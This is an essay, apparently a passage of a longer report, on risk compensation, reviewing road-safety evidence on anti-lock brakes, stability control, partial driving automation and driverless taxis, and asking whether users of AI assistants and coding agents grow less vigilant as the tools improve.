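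The fall in pedestrian deaths is some evidence against the idea that drivers became careless. It is weaker evidence than a similar fall after seat belts would be, because ABS, unlike a seat belt, can directly help a driver avoid a pedestrian. Pedestrian deaths also did not fall on wet, snowy or icy roads, where ABS should activate most often.

### Why did more cars run off the road?

In earlier American data, from 1989 to 1993, ABS was associated with 28% more fatal run-off-road crashes, compared with 9% in the later data. This may be because drivers didn't know how to use the new brakes. People had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which can keep ABS from working properly, and some may have lifted their foot when the pedal shook. From 1995, NHTSA and the car industry ran a campaign to teach drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer".

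The timing fits this explanation, and so does the finding that newer cars in the later data had about the same increase as older ones. If better equipment had solved the problem, the newer cars should have done better. Kahane and Dang suggest that some drivers may still misuse ABS because it activates too rarely to give them much practice. These drivers get too little feedback, but on an emergency skill rather than on their day-to-day vigilance.

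Over-steering is another possible explanation. When a driver brakes hard and swerves in panic, a car without ABS may lock its front wheels and slide straight ahead, while a car with ABS follows the steering wheel, perhaps off the road. This would help explain why the largest increases were in crashes where a car hit something like a tree side-on, which usually means it was already spinning. Fatal crashes of this kind rose by 30% overall and by 85% on wet, snowy or icy roads.

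NHTSA researchers tested this idea in a driving simulator and on a test track, where they suddenly moved a foam model of a car into the driver's path. Some people steered too much, but few left the road as a result. Kahane and Dang think a milder version of the idea is still possible. On a wet road, hard braking uses up much of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering may start a spin that ABS can't stop.

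In 2002, Harless and Hoffer proposed that drunk drivers were responsible. From 1993 to 1995, in cars with ABS, drivers who had been drinking were involved in 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while other drivers were involved in 11% fewer. By 1996 to 1998, the increase had disappeared even among drivers who had been drinking. Harless and Hoffer suggested that drinking drivers had at first been especially bad at using ABS.

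Kahane and Dang repeated the comparison with the later data. Their first result was in line with the earlier finding, with fatal run-off-road crashes up 54% among drinkers and down 1% among others, but it depended on a small control group of drinking drivers. That group had 272 control crashes in cars that mostly lacked ABS and 205 in cars that mostly had it, which, taken literally, would mean that people drink much less when their car has ABS. When Kahane and Dang used all drivers' control crashes instead, the increases were 9% for drinkers and 2% for others. Drinking may still be part of the explanation, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the 54% suggests.

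Run-off-road crashes on slippery roads rose with ABS in all four groups of models that Kahane and Dang examined. In one group, the manufacturers had removed ABS as standard equipment, and the cars that lost it had fewer such crashes. Unrelated changes to the cars, such as more powerful engines, probably don't explain the increase, because they would have had to produce the same pattern when models lost ABS as when they gained it.

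### Do people drive differently with ABS?

If drivers with ABS take more risks, this should be visible in how they drive. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speed of 7,464 vehicles from bridges over four highways in Ohio and used licence plates to identify which had ABS. Vehicles with ABS averaged 69.9 miles an hour, and the others averaged 69.5. After accounting for the site, the road surface and the age of the vehicle, the researchers found no significant difference in speed between the two groups.

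Even if the difference of 0.4 miles an hour were real, it could hardly explain a 34% increase in fatal run-off-road crashes on slippery roads. But Mazzae and colleagues measured only speed, in daylight, on mostly straight divided highways, and usually when no rain or snow was falling. Drivers might have taken bends faster on country roads, or a small group of reckless drivers might have changed their behaviour without changing the average speed much.

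*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) describes a second government study, which recorded driving in more detail. The researchers lent identical cars to 12 commuters for two months each. The ABS worked for one of those months. For the other month, the researchers disabled the ABS by removing its fuse and hid every sign that the car had it. They told the drivers only that the study was testing equipment for recording normal driving.

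The drivers did not go faster, accelerate harder, steer more abruptly or change lanes differently with ABS. They followed other cars slightly less closely, averaging 1.5 seconds behind instead of 1.4, but this difference could be due to chance, and the distance sensors worked for only half the drivers. The study could detect large differences between people. Drivers aged 18 to 25 drove about 60% of their recorded miles at least 5 miles an hour over the speed limit, compared with about 16% for those aged 40 to 60. But with so few participants, it could easily have missed a modest effect of ABS.

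The study also shows that ABS rarely removes a warning by preventing a skid. It activated only 17 times, although the participants, who had long commutes, must have driven about 20,000 miles in total with it switched on. Of the 15 activations that the researchers could examine on video, at most one was an emergency, and many happened when the driver braked over a bump. ABS would activate more often in snow, but in ordinary driving these commuters had few skids to learn from, with or without ABS.

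Drivers did change their behaviour in an earlier closed-course experiment by Smiley and Rochford, which both government reports describe. People who were told about the benefits of ABS and practised hard braking with it then drove faster on both wet and dry roads. Those who were told the same things but did not practise were not significantly faster than people without ABS.

Differences in drivers' knowledge and experience of ABS may explain why the Munich taxi drivers adapted to it and the Ohio commuters did not. People can adapt to a device once they know what it does and have felt it work, but ordinary drivers often know little about their brakes. Mazzae and colleagues describe a national survey in which 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had ABS. Taxi drivers probably learn much more about it because they drive all day and often brake hard in city traffic.

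### What happened with stability control?

Stability control seems to have prevented many more serious crashes than anti-lock brakes (ABS) did. *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on crashes* (Høye, 2011) combined 12 studies and found that ESC prevents about 40% of crashes in which the driver loses control. Rollovers fell by 50% and run-off-road crashes by 40%, while crashes between vehicles hardly changed. ESC also prevented a larger share of fatal crashes than of non-fatal ones, whereas ABS showed the opposite pattern.

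Høye thinks these figures are probably somewhat too high, partly because people who drive cars with ESC seem to be safer drivers anyway. Some drivers may take more risks with ESC, and fatal crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or animals increased, as they might if drivers became less careful. But Høye thinks such behaviour is unlikely to cancel the benefit, perhaps because drivers don't know much about ESC.

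Af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024) make the sharpest criticism of these estimates in *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*. They argue that safety-minded people were more likely to buy cars with ESC when it was new, and that drivers may take years to adapt, longer than the studies last. They also point out that a large reduction in one kind of crash can be a small reduction overall. In a Canadian study, ESC was associated with 41% fewer of the crashes that the researchers thought it could prevent, but only 10% fewer crashes in total.

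They also object to the choice of control crashes, which most ESC studies use much as Kahane and Dang did. Suppose a group of cars without ESC has 100 loss-of-control crashes and 100 rear-end crashes. With ESC, the drivers become careless and have 125 rear-end crashes, but still 100 loss-of-control crashes. A researcher who treats rear-end crashes as the control would see the ratio fall from 1 to 0.8 and conclude that ESC had prevented 20% of loss-of-control crashes. In fact it would have prevented none, and there would be 25 more crashes than before.

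These problems are good reasons for caution, but af Wåhlberg and Dorn found little sign that they had greatly distorted the results. Across 57 samples from 23 studies, the average effects were close to those in earlier reviews. The estimates fell slightly over time, which could mean that drivers were adapting or that early buyers had been unusually careful, but af Wåhlberg and Dorn call the evidence for either explanation "very weak". Results varied so much between studies that they declined to give an exact figure for the benefit.

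Af Wåhlberg and Dorn's other study, *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (2023), does not use control crashes. They used American data from 1991 to 2021 to check whether fatal crashes fell as much as earlier estimates implied when ESC spread through the country's cars. They found that fatal crashes of the relevant kinds were already declining before ESC arrived and declined more slowly afterwards. They detected no effect on single-vehicle crashes, and the effect on rollovers was at most two thirds of what earlier studies had estimated.

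This method has the same weakness as Peltzman's study of car safety rules, because it depends on knowing how many people would have died without the device. If something else made driving more dangerous in those years, such as drivers using phones, it could hide a real benefit. The two studies by af Wåhlberg and Dorn leave the size of the benefit uncertain, but they don't show that ESC made drivers so careless that it did more harm than good. To settle the matter, af Wåhlberg and Dorn recommend a longer version of the Munich trial, with drivers assigned to cars at random and followed for years.

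### Why did the two devices have such different results?

Af Wåhlberg and Dorn find it peculiar that two such similar systems had such different effects, and say that nobody has investigated why. Kahane and Dang offer a plausible explanation. ABS stops the wheels from locking, but the driver must still brake firmly and steer well. If she turns too sharply or takes a bend too fast, ABS usually can't stop the resulting spin, but ESC responds to the spin itself, whether or not she is braking.

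On this account, ABS prevents many small skids but leaves the driver to handle some of the most dangerous ones, while ESC works on both small and large skids. ESC hides more warnings than ABS does, because it also corrects slides that begin with steering. If hiding skids were enough to make drivers dangerously careless, ESC should have had worse results than ABS.

Every car with ESC in these evaluations also had ABS, so the comparison isn't perfect. An earlier NHTSA study, which Kahane and Dang cite, found that adding ESC to cars that already had ABS reduced their fatal run-off-road crashes by 36%. Drivers in both groups had already lost the warning that comes from locked wheels, so the result would not show any carelessness this caused. But the 36% reduction is much larger than the 9% increase that came with ABS. Cars with both devices should therefore have about 30% fewer fatal run-off-road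 crashes than cars with neither, even if carelessness caused the whole increase.

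## What happens when a car drives itself and a person must watch?

Stability control works even if the driver hasn't noticed that the car is sliding, and a seat belt protects her even if she is asleep. Carelessness may reduce the benefit, but both devices still work. Partial driving automation steers and controls speed, but it is safe only if she pays attention. If the system fails to detect a stopped lorry and she does not react, the car may drive into it.

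The system also removes her usual reason for paying attention. A driver who looks away while steering soon drifts out of her lane and realizes she has been careless. With partial automation, the car usually stays in its lane whether she looks or not, so she can ignore the road for miles without anything going wrong.

Many cars with partial automation also have automatic emergency braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research group funded by American insurers, explains that emergency braking acts only when a danger arises and that most drivers leave it on all the time. Partial automation controls the car continuously, and most drivers switch it on only occasionally.

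### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments in which Volvo researchers tested how well people supervise a car that drives almost perfectly. The 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation. Each sat at the wheel on a test track for about 30 minutes while the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The vehicle ahead then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it. Participants could also have glimpsed the obstacle some seconds earlier, as they came round a bend.

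In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the car could drive itself the whole way but asked them to supervise it. In the other two, they told drivers that the car had limitations and that they were responsible for stepping in. The third also included half an hour of training, with a video about obstacles the car would not detect. Some drivers also got reminders when they looked away for too long or took their hands off the wheel.

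| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instructions | None | None, as the car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual | To watch the road | 5 (31%) |
| 3 | 30 | Training | To watch the road | 7 (23%) |
| 3 | 30 | Training | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 (30%) |

In the first experiment, which had no reminders, 11 of the 30 participants looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, one of them for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. Reminders largely fixed this in the second experiment, where nobody looked away for more than eight seconds.

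Of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments, 21 (28%) still hit the obstacle. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the videos and found that all but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Some of those who crashed never touched the steering wheel. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. One driver said they had trusted the car because it "had acted error-free during the drive thus far".

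Inattention was not the whole problem, because getting people to look at the road and hold the wheel did not prevent the crashes. These drivers could see the obstacle and could have steered around it, as the other 72% did, but they were waiting for the car to do it. This is closer to automation bias than to complacency, because they took the car's failure to react as a sign that they did not need to react either. Bainbridge's operators failed because they did not look, did not take in what they saw, or had lost the skill to judge it. A driver who sees a car in her lane has none of these problems, but she may still wrongly expect her own car to avoid it.

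The experiments don't completely separate the effects of expectation and attention. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road earlier in the drive. In the third experiment, 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who didn't crash. Drivers who had watched less may have needed longer to work out what was happening once they looked.

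Drivers who trusted the car more were also more likely to crash. Of the 46 who said they had high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 with low trust. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, so people who had just hit something may have reported more trust to explain why they did nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore call the link an association, not a cause.

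The experiments also don't show that the car's good record created the trust, because no group rode in a less reliable car. The second experiment came closest to testing this. Halfway through the drive, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers let it drift. Fifteen minutes later, 31% of the drivers hit the garbage bag, about the same as the 27% in the third experiment, where the car had made no such error. The comparison is rough because the groups had different training, but it gives no sign that one visible error prepared people for a different kind.

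The setting may have exaggerated the problem. People knew they were in a study, researchers sat in the back, and some said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. The study also had no group that drove the car themselves. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found that people began responding to hazards later, and closer to a collision, with partial automation than when they drove themselves.

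### What changes after weeks of use

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars for a month and filmed them on ordinary trips. This can show how drivers' behavior changes as they get used to a car, which half an hour on a test track can't. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes the first study with a Volvo system called Pilot Assist, in which drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Once they were used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

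A second Volvo study, of 29 drivers in three groups, found a less consistent pattern. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that in the second half of the month, people were more likely to be distracted or to drive hands-free with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but the groups differed. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that one group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system, with little change between the first two weeks and the last two.

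The second study supports both explanations of low vigilance. Some drivers became more distracted as they grew comfortable with the system, while others were highly distracted from the start. The second group's distraction may also be a response to automation, since people did distracting things much less when driving manually. But distraction from the start doesn't fit a slow loss of vigilance as evidence of the car's reliability builds up.

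Drivers also adapt to the reminders. In another month-long study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot. Fast Company Middle East reports that they covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They typically responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and this stopped most warnings from escalating. According to IIHS, many quickly learned the timing of the reminders and could fit other activities around them. Drivers can therefore get better at answering reminders without getting better at watching the road.

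These studies measured how distracted drivers were, but didn't test whether distracted drivers missed more failures. A driver who eats a sandwich on an empty motorway may put it down when traffic gets heavy. Each group also had only about 10 drivers, so a few unusual people could account for much of the difference between groups.

### A trained monitor in Tempe

Car owners get little training in how to supervise automation, but a professional monitor can also fail. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended its system to eventually drive without supervision, but during testing a person sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed.

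The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and included practice with dummies that stepped into the road. She had supervised the car on this route 73 times. Uber had never disciplined her and had rewarded her performance a few months before the crash.

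| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian but did not recognise her as one |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a bend, where an attentive driver would probably have been able to see her |
| About 2 | The last chance to stop in time by braking fully |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent but held back from braking |
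| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

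Uber's engineers had made the car depend more on the operator's attention. They had programmed the system to wait a second before braking hard in an emergency, partly to avoid braking for false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. They had also switched off the car's original emergency braking because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and the original braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them.

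About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. Supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the cars' inward-facing cameras, but over about ten months they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The crash itself is weaker evidence that the system's reliability caused her distraction. Nobody had reviewed earlier recordings of her, so we can't tell whether she became less careful over 73 trips or had used her phone from the beginning. The system was also still in development, and about 19 minutes before the crash it had disengaged and required her to take over. She tagged the event on a tablet and switched the system back on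 ten seconds later, with the show still streaming.

She did not see the pedestrian until it was too late, whereas the drivers on Volvo's test track saw the obstacle and waited. A measure that made her look at the road might have prevented the Tempe crash, but it would not have helped the Volvo drivers.

Ordinary drivers using partial automation have also had fatal crashes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Such cases show that the danger is real, but they don't show whether these drivers would have crashed less often without BlueCruise.

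### Does partial automation lead to more crashes?

The most detailed comparison so far found no clear effect of partial automation on crashes, in either direction. In 2024, IIHS and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on insurance claims and police records for Nissan and BMW cars. Cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had fewer crashes. For example, Nissan Rogues with these features were 49% less likely than unequipped ones to run into the vehicle ahead. Rogues that also had partial automation were 62% less likely than unequipped ones to do so.

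Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that this apparent extra benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. One possible explanation is headlights, since Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good ones, and the difference in crashes was greatest in the dark. Among BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to how often cars left their lane.

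These results don't show that partial automation is harmless. Suppose people use it for a tenth of their driving and crash 50% more often per mile while it is on. If their crash risk would otherwise be the same on every mile, their total crashes would rise by 5%, which would be hard to detect in such data. The records did not show whether the system was on during a crash. They also can't distinguish a system that has no effect on safety from one that prevents some crashes but causes as many through inattention, an offset of 100%. The cars were 2013 to 2019 models, and newer systems may work better.

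CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports on a study of more than 700,000 crashes involving General Motors cars from model years 2020 to 2024. Injury crashes were 57% less likely with automatic emergency braking and 14% less likely with lane keep assist. These figures cover individual features, so they don't show what happens when a car controls both steering and speed while the driver only watches.

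American regulators require manufacturers to report certain crashes involving partially automated cars, as Espeland (2026) explains in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, a presentation by the US road safety agency. But calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven with the system on.

Even with mileage data, a simple comparison of crash rates could mislead. *Driving with Influence* (2026) points out that people use partial automation mainly on motorways, where crashes per mile are typically less frequent than on city streets. Suppose manual drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and three on city streets, and drive equally far on each, for an average of two. A system used only on motorways that raised the rate there to 1.2 would seem 40% safer than manual driving, even though it made motorways 20% more dangerous.

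### Cars with nobody watching

Some cars now drive themselves with no human monitor on board. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared human drivers' crash rates with those of Waymo's driverless taxis, which covered about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes that caused injury.

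The difference ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the taxis had driven relatively little. The researchers also had to judge which of the taxis' crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police, because companies must report minor incidents that people often don't. They counted 64 driverless crashes, so different judgements could change the result somewhat, though hardly enough to erase the 68% gap. Road type also affects crash rates, so *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* gives separate rates for freeways and surface streets to let researchers compare driverless cars with people on similar roads.

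No one inside a driverless taxi is there to catch its errors, but these taxis still crash less than human drivers do because they make so few serious errors. Partially automated cars still make too many to go without a driver's supervision, and the automation makes it harder for the driver to stay attentive.

The contrast doesn't prove that removing the monitor makes a car safer, because Waymo's system is also far more capable than those in ordinary cars and operates only in certain places and conditions. A fairer test would compare the same cars on the same roads with and without a person at the wheel. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that the researchers judged serious enough to report, 25 happened under human supervision, but the published crash rate covers only driverless miles.

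## How far does the evidence from cars apply to AI?

People compensate for some safety measures and not for others. In 2000, James Hedlund reviewed the research in a lecture on injury prevention and suggested four conditions that help predict which. Vrolix presents them as rules of thumb, under which people are unlikely to compensate for a measure unless all four hold:

1. They notice it.
2. It affects them, for example by making a task easier or making them feel safer.
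3. They have a reason to change their behaviour, such as wanting to arrive sooner.
4. They are free to change it.

These conditions can suggest where to expect little compensation, but not how much to expect elsewhere. The table applies them to the road safety devices and to AI assistants. It also covers whether the protection works when the user isn't paying attention and whether she soon finds out when it fails, two differences that matter more for AI. The entries are judgements based on the studies of each device, not Hedlund's ratings.

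| Measure | Does the user notice it? | Does it affect her? | Has she a reason to change? | Is she free to change? | Does it work without her vigilance? | Do failures show soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt | Yes, but less once it is a habit | She may feel safer | Faster trips | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a crash |
| Bicycle helmet | Yes, but less once it is a habit | She may feel safer | Faster rides | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a crash |
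| Anti-lock brakes | Rarely, except in hard braking | She can steer while braking | Faster trips | Yes | Partly, as she must brake and steer | Yes, in a skid or crash |
| Stability control | Rarely | Little | Faster trips | Yes | Mostly | Yes, in a skid or crash |
| Partial driving automation | Constantly | It does most of the driving | Time for other things | Partly, as the car reminds her to watch | No | Usually within seconds |
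| AI assistant | Constantly | It does much of the work | Time saved, more work done | Usually | Fewer errors help her anyway, but catching the rest takes vigilance | Sometimes at once, sometimes never |

The first column fits some of the results. Drivers seldom notice stability control, and it seems to prevent many crashes. The Munich taxi drivers probably knew their anti-lock brakes well, and they adapted to them more than the Ohio commuters did. But the findings on helmets conflict, even though cyclists notice their helmets. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed and another in which motorcyclists with helmets tended to speed.

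AI assistants seem to meet all four conditions, though the first needs qualifying. A user will almost certainly notice the assistant, but she may not notice that it has become more reliable, because its record may already have looked perfect. She may learn more about the improvement from the assistant's reputation than from its work.

Vrolix describes Klebelsberg's theory of why this could be dangerous. Klebelsberg distinguished how safe a road is from how safe people feel on it, and argued that safety declines when people's feeling of safety grows faster than the road's actual safety. By the same reasoning, improvements to an AI assistant would be safest if users didn't notice them, and a celebrated new version that was only slightly better could do harm.

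Vrolix's review cites Lund and O'Neill, who argued in 1986 that people compensate more for measures that prevent crashes than for those that reduce injuries, because drivers often get immediate feedback from measures that prevent crashes. By that reasoning, users should compensate more for a more reliable assistant, which saves them work every day, than drivers do for a seat belt.

Elvik proposed that people are more likely to relax when a danger is reduced if they had been taking care because of it. A driver who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up when it is widened. Likewise, an office manager who opened folders because she feared mistakes may stop as her fear fades, but one who never opened them has no such precaution to give up.

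### Why weak compensation for belts does not clear AI

A seat belt that prevents 45% of deaths in crashes still protects a driver who is looking at her phone. She would have to crash 82% more often to cancel its benefit to herself. But a user's check on an AI assistant gives no protection unless she makes it, so a much smaller change in behaviour can do as much damage.

Suppose an assistant starts making half as many errors, and its user, who used to catch 90% of them, now catches 80%. She is only a little less careful, but the share she misses has doubled from 10% to 20%, so just as many errors get through as before, an offset of 100%. If the errors she misses are also more serious than before, she is worse off.

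Drivers also have better reasons to stay careful than many AI users. A driver who speeds up risks her own life, while an employee who approves an agent's request without reading it may be risking a customer's records. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which tests language models for human biases, notes that researchers have discussed risk compensation almost exclusively in relation to personal injury and health.

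Insurance may be a closer parallel than seat belts in such cases. Vrolix describes what economists call *moral hazard*, in which an insured driver may take less care because the insurer pays for the damage and can't see how she drives. An employee is in a similar position if she gets credit for finishing work quickly and someone else deals with the mistakes.

Finally, a driver who becomes too bold may have a near miss, such as braking late and stopping just short of the car ahead. The fright can make her more careful before she crashes. An AI user gets no such warning from errors she doesn't notice, so she could keep growing less vigilant for months.

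### Why the small offsets still matter

These differences show that a large offset is possible for AI, but not that it is likely. Road safety experiments repeatedly found changes in behaviour that seemed alarming, yet death records showed that most measures still helped. Belt laws, for example, saved lives, and the offset was probably well below 60%. The Dutch experiment in which people drove faster with belts on might, on its own, have led people to expect the laws to fail.

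Most of the evidence on AI resembles the Dutch experiment because it measures behaviour rather than harm. Even if a study found that users checked a better assistant half as often as the one it replaced, the better assistant might still do much less harm.

Errors that an assistant no longer makes can't hurt anyone, whether or not a user is watching. In this respect, better reliability resembles stability control, which works without the driver's attention. Lost vigilance is least likely to cancel this benefit where people were poor at checking to begin with. The testers who saw a dangerous command early in a session caught only about 17% of such commands. If the number of dangerous commands halved and these testers stopped reading the prompts, about 40% fewer would get through.

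The car evidence is a good reason not to assume that reduced vigilance will completely offset improvements in AI, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the offset. Anti-lock brakes left fatal crashes about level, and nobody has convincingly explained why. In Lijo's model, a user who knows an assistant's error rate and values her time can let through as many errors after a fivefold improvement in the assistant as she did before.

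### Do people hand over more when they feel safer?

A user can give up some of her extra safety without checking any less carefully, by giving the assistant more tasks or tasks where mistakes do more harm. This is risk compensation in the strict sense, and it has a parallel in driving. Vrolix mentions 1982 work by Orr that extended Peltzman's idea beyond speed to choices such as driving in bad weather, driving when tired, or being more willing to let teenagers drive.

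Suppose an assistant's error rate halves and its user catches the same share of errors as before. If she gives it 60% more tasks and each missed error does 25% more damage, the harm formula gives the same total as before (0.5 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 1). But that total counts only harm from the assistant's errors. If she would otherwise have done the extra tasks herself and made more mistakes, giving them to the assistant reduces harm overall.

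In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested whether people take more risk when an aid is more reliable. In one experiment, 51 students watched a computer inflate simulated balloons and decided when to stop it. They earned more for a bigger balloon but nothing if it burst. A warning sometimes flashed when a balloon was about half full. Before each balloon, the students learned whether the chance of a warning was 20%, 50% or 80%.

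Balloons that didn't burst averaged 32.5 pumps with the least reliable warnings and 37.4, about 15% more, with the most reliable ones. The number of balloons that burst did not differ significantly, so the students seem to have used the better warnings mainly to earn more rather than to burst fewer balloons.

This looks like compensation, but it isn't necessarily carelessness. A student who saw the warning knew that the balloon could grow a good deal more, so continuing was sensible. She also knew how reliable the warnings were, whereas an AI user usually has to guess. In another of Chen and Zhang's experiments, automation made people more cautious. They stopped earlier when a computer did the pumping than when they pressed the key for each pump (14.8 pumps against 17.0), so automation's effect on risk-taking depends on more than how much work the machine does.

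The work people give to AI assistants seems to be becoming more valuable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The estimated cost of buying the same work on a freelance marketplace rose by an average of 27% per session. The share of sessions spent deploying, configuring or otherwise operating software rose from 14% to 21%.

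Higher-value work isn't always riskier, since a valuable program may be easy to repair and a low-value command may delete a database. The analysis also compared sessions in different months without following the same people, so the rise in value could come from new customers or more capable models. The rise therefore doesn't show that people took on riskier work because they had come to trust the agent.

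Experienced users of Anthropic's chat assistant bring it more serious work, but they also seem to stay more involved. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to use the assistant for work, more likely to go back and forth with it to improve a result, and much less likely to give it an instruction and leave it to do the task. If growing trust simply led people to hand over more, the longer-standing users should have been more likely to leave it to do the task.

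### Do experienced users supervise agents less?

Users of coding agents show a different pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. The share rose gradually with experience, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust builds over time.

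But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone stops it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This could be a better use of people's attention. They catch so few dangerous commands when approving each one that they may lose little by giving up that check. They reject the agent's plans far more often than its individual requests, so they may supervise more effectively by watching the overall direction of the work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

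The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it appears. Users who have switched approvals off can no longer correct the agent by refusing a request, so they have to interrupt it instead. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

Most interruptions probably had little to do with preventing serious harm. When Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 of them, the most common reason was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

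Interrupting also works only if the user notices the problem in time. She has a good chance of stopping an agent that spends ten minutes building the wrong feature, but if it deletes a folder, the files may be gone before she has read the command. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions it examined among business customers and other developers were irreversible, but approval in advance matters most for those actions.

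Careful checking matters most where mistakes could do the most damage, but the survey by Wu and colleagues gives some evidence that people don't check most carefully there. Developers who gave agents more autonomy more often approved actions without close review, and the researchers found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

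The survey also suggests that how much autonomy developers give an AI agent depends more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security explained about 2%. Most of the variation was unexplained, and may partly reflect individual developers' reasons for trusting an agent with one job but not another. The answers are also self-reported, so a developer who is more honest about her habits may look more careless.

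The February figures also don't show that experience caused the change. The study's comparison by experience included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Even someone who joined the next day would have had to average about five sessions a day until Anthropic published the study to reach 750 sessions. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let an agent work alone from the start, and people who had a bad experience early on may have left.

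The product's settings could also explain part of the rise. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users may have approved actions manually only because they hadn't yet changed the setting. An office manager's work may also differ from programming, where tests can catch many mistakes before anyone uses the result. Anthropic acknowledges both points and suggests that the change may be slower or take another form in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

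A drop in human interventions can't settle the question either. In Anthropic's records of its own staff, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have become less vigilant, or they may have had fewer mistakes to correct. The study doesn't report how many mistakes they missed.

### What data would show an offset for AI?

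As with seat belt laws, researchers would need to compare the actual fall in harm with the fall they would expect if nobody changed their behavior. Engineers can often estimate the expected fall for a road safety measure, and Science Serving Society gives the example of a better guardrail.

For AI, researchers could find the expected fall by giving an old and a new assistant the same requests and counting the errors of each severity. They would also need to know what share of errors at each severity users caught with the old assistant. To measure the actual fall, they would have to count the errors that got past users and did damage, including damage to other people. They might use records of files restored from backups, reversed payments and customer complaints.

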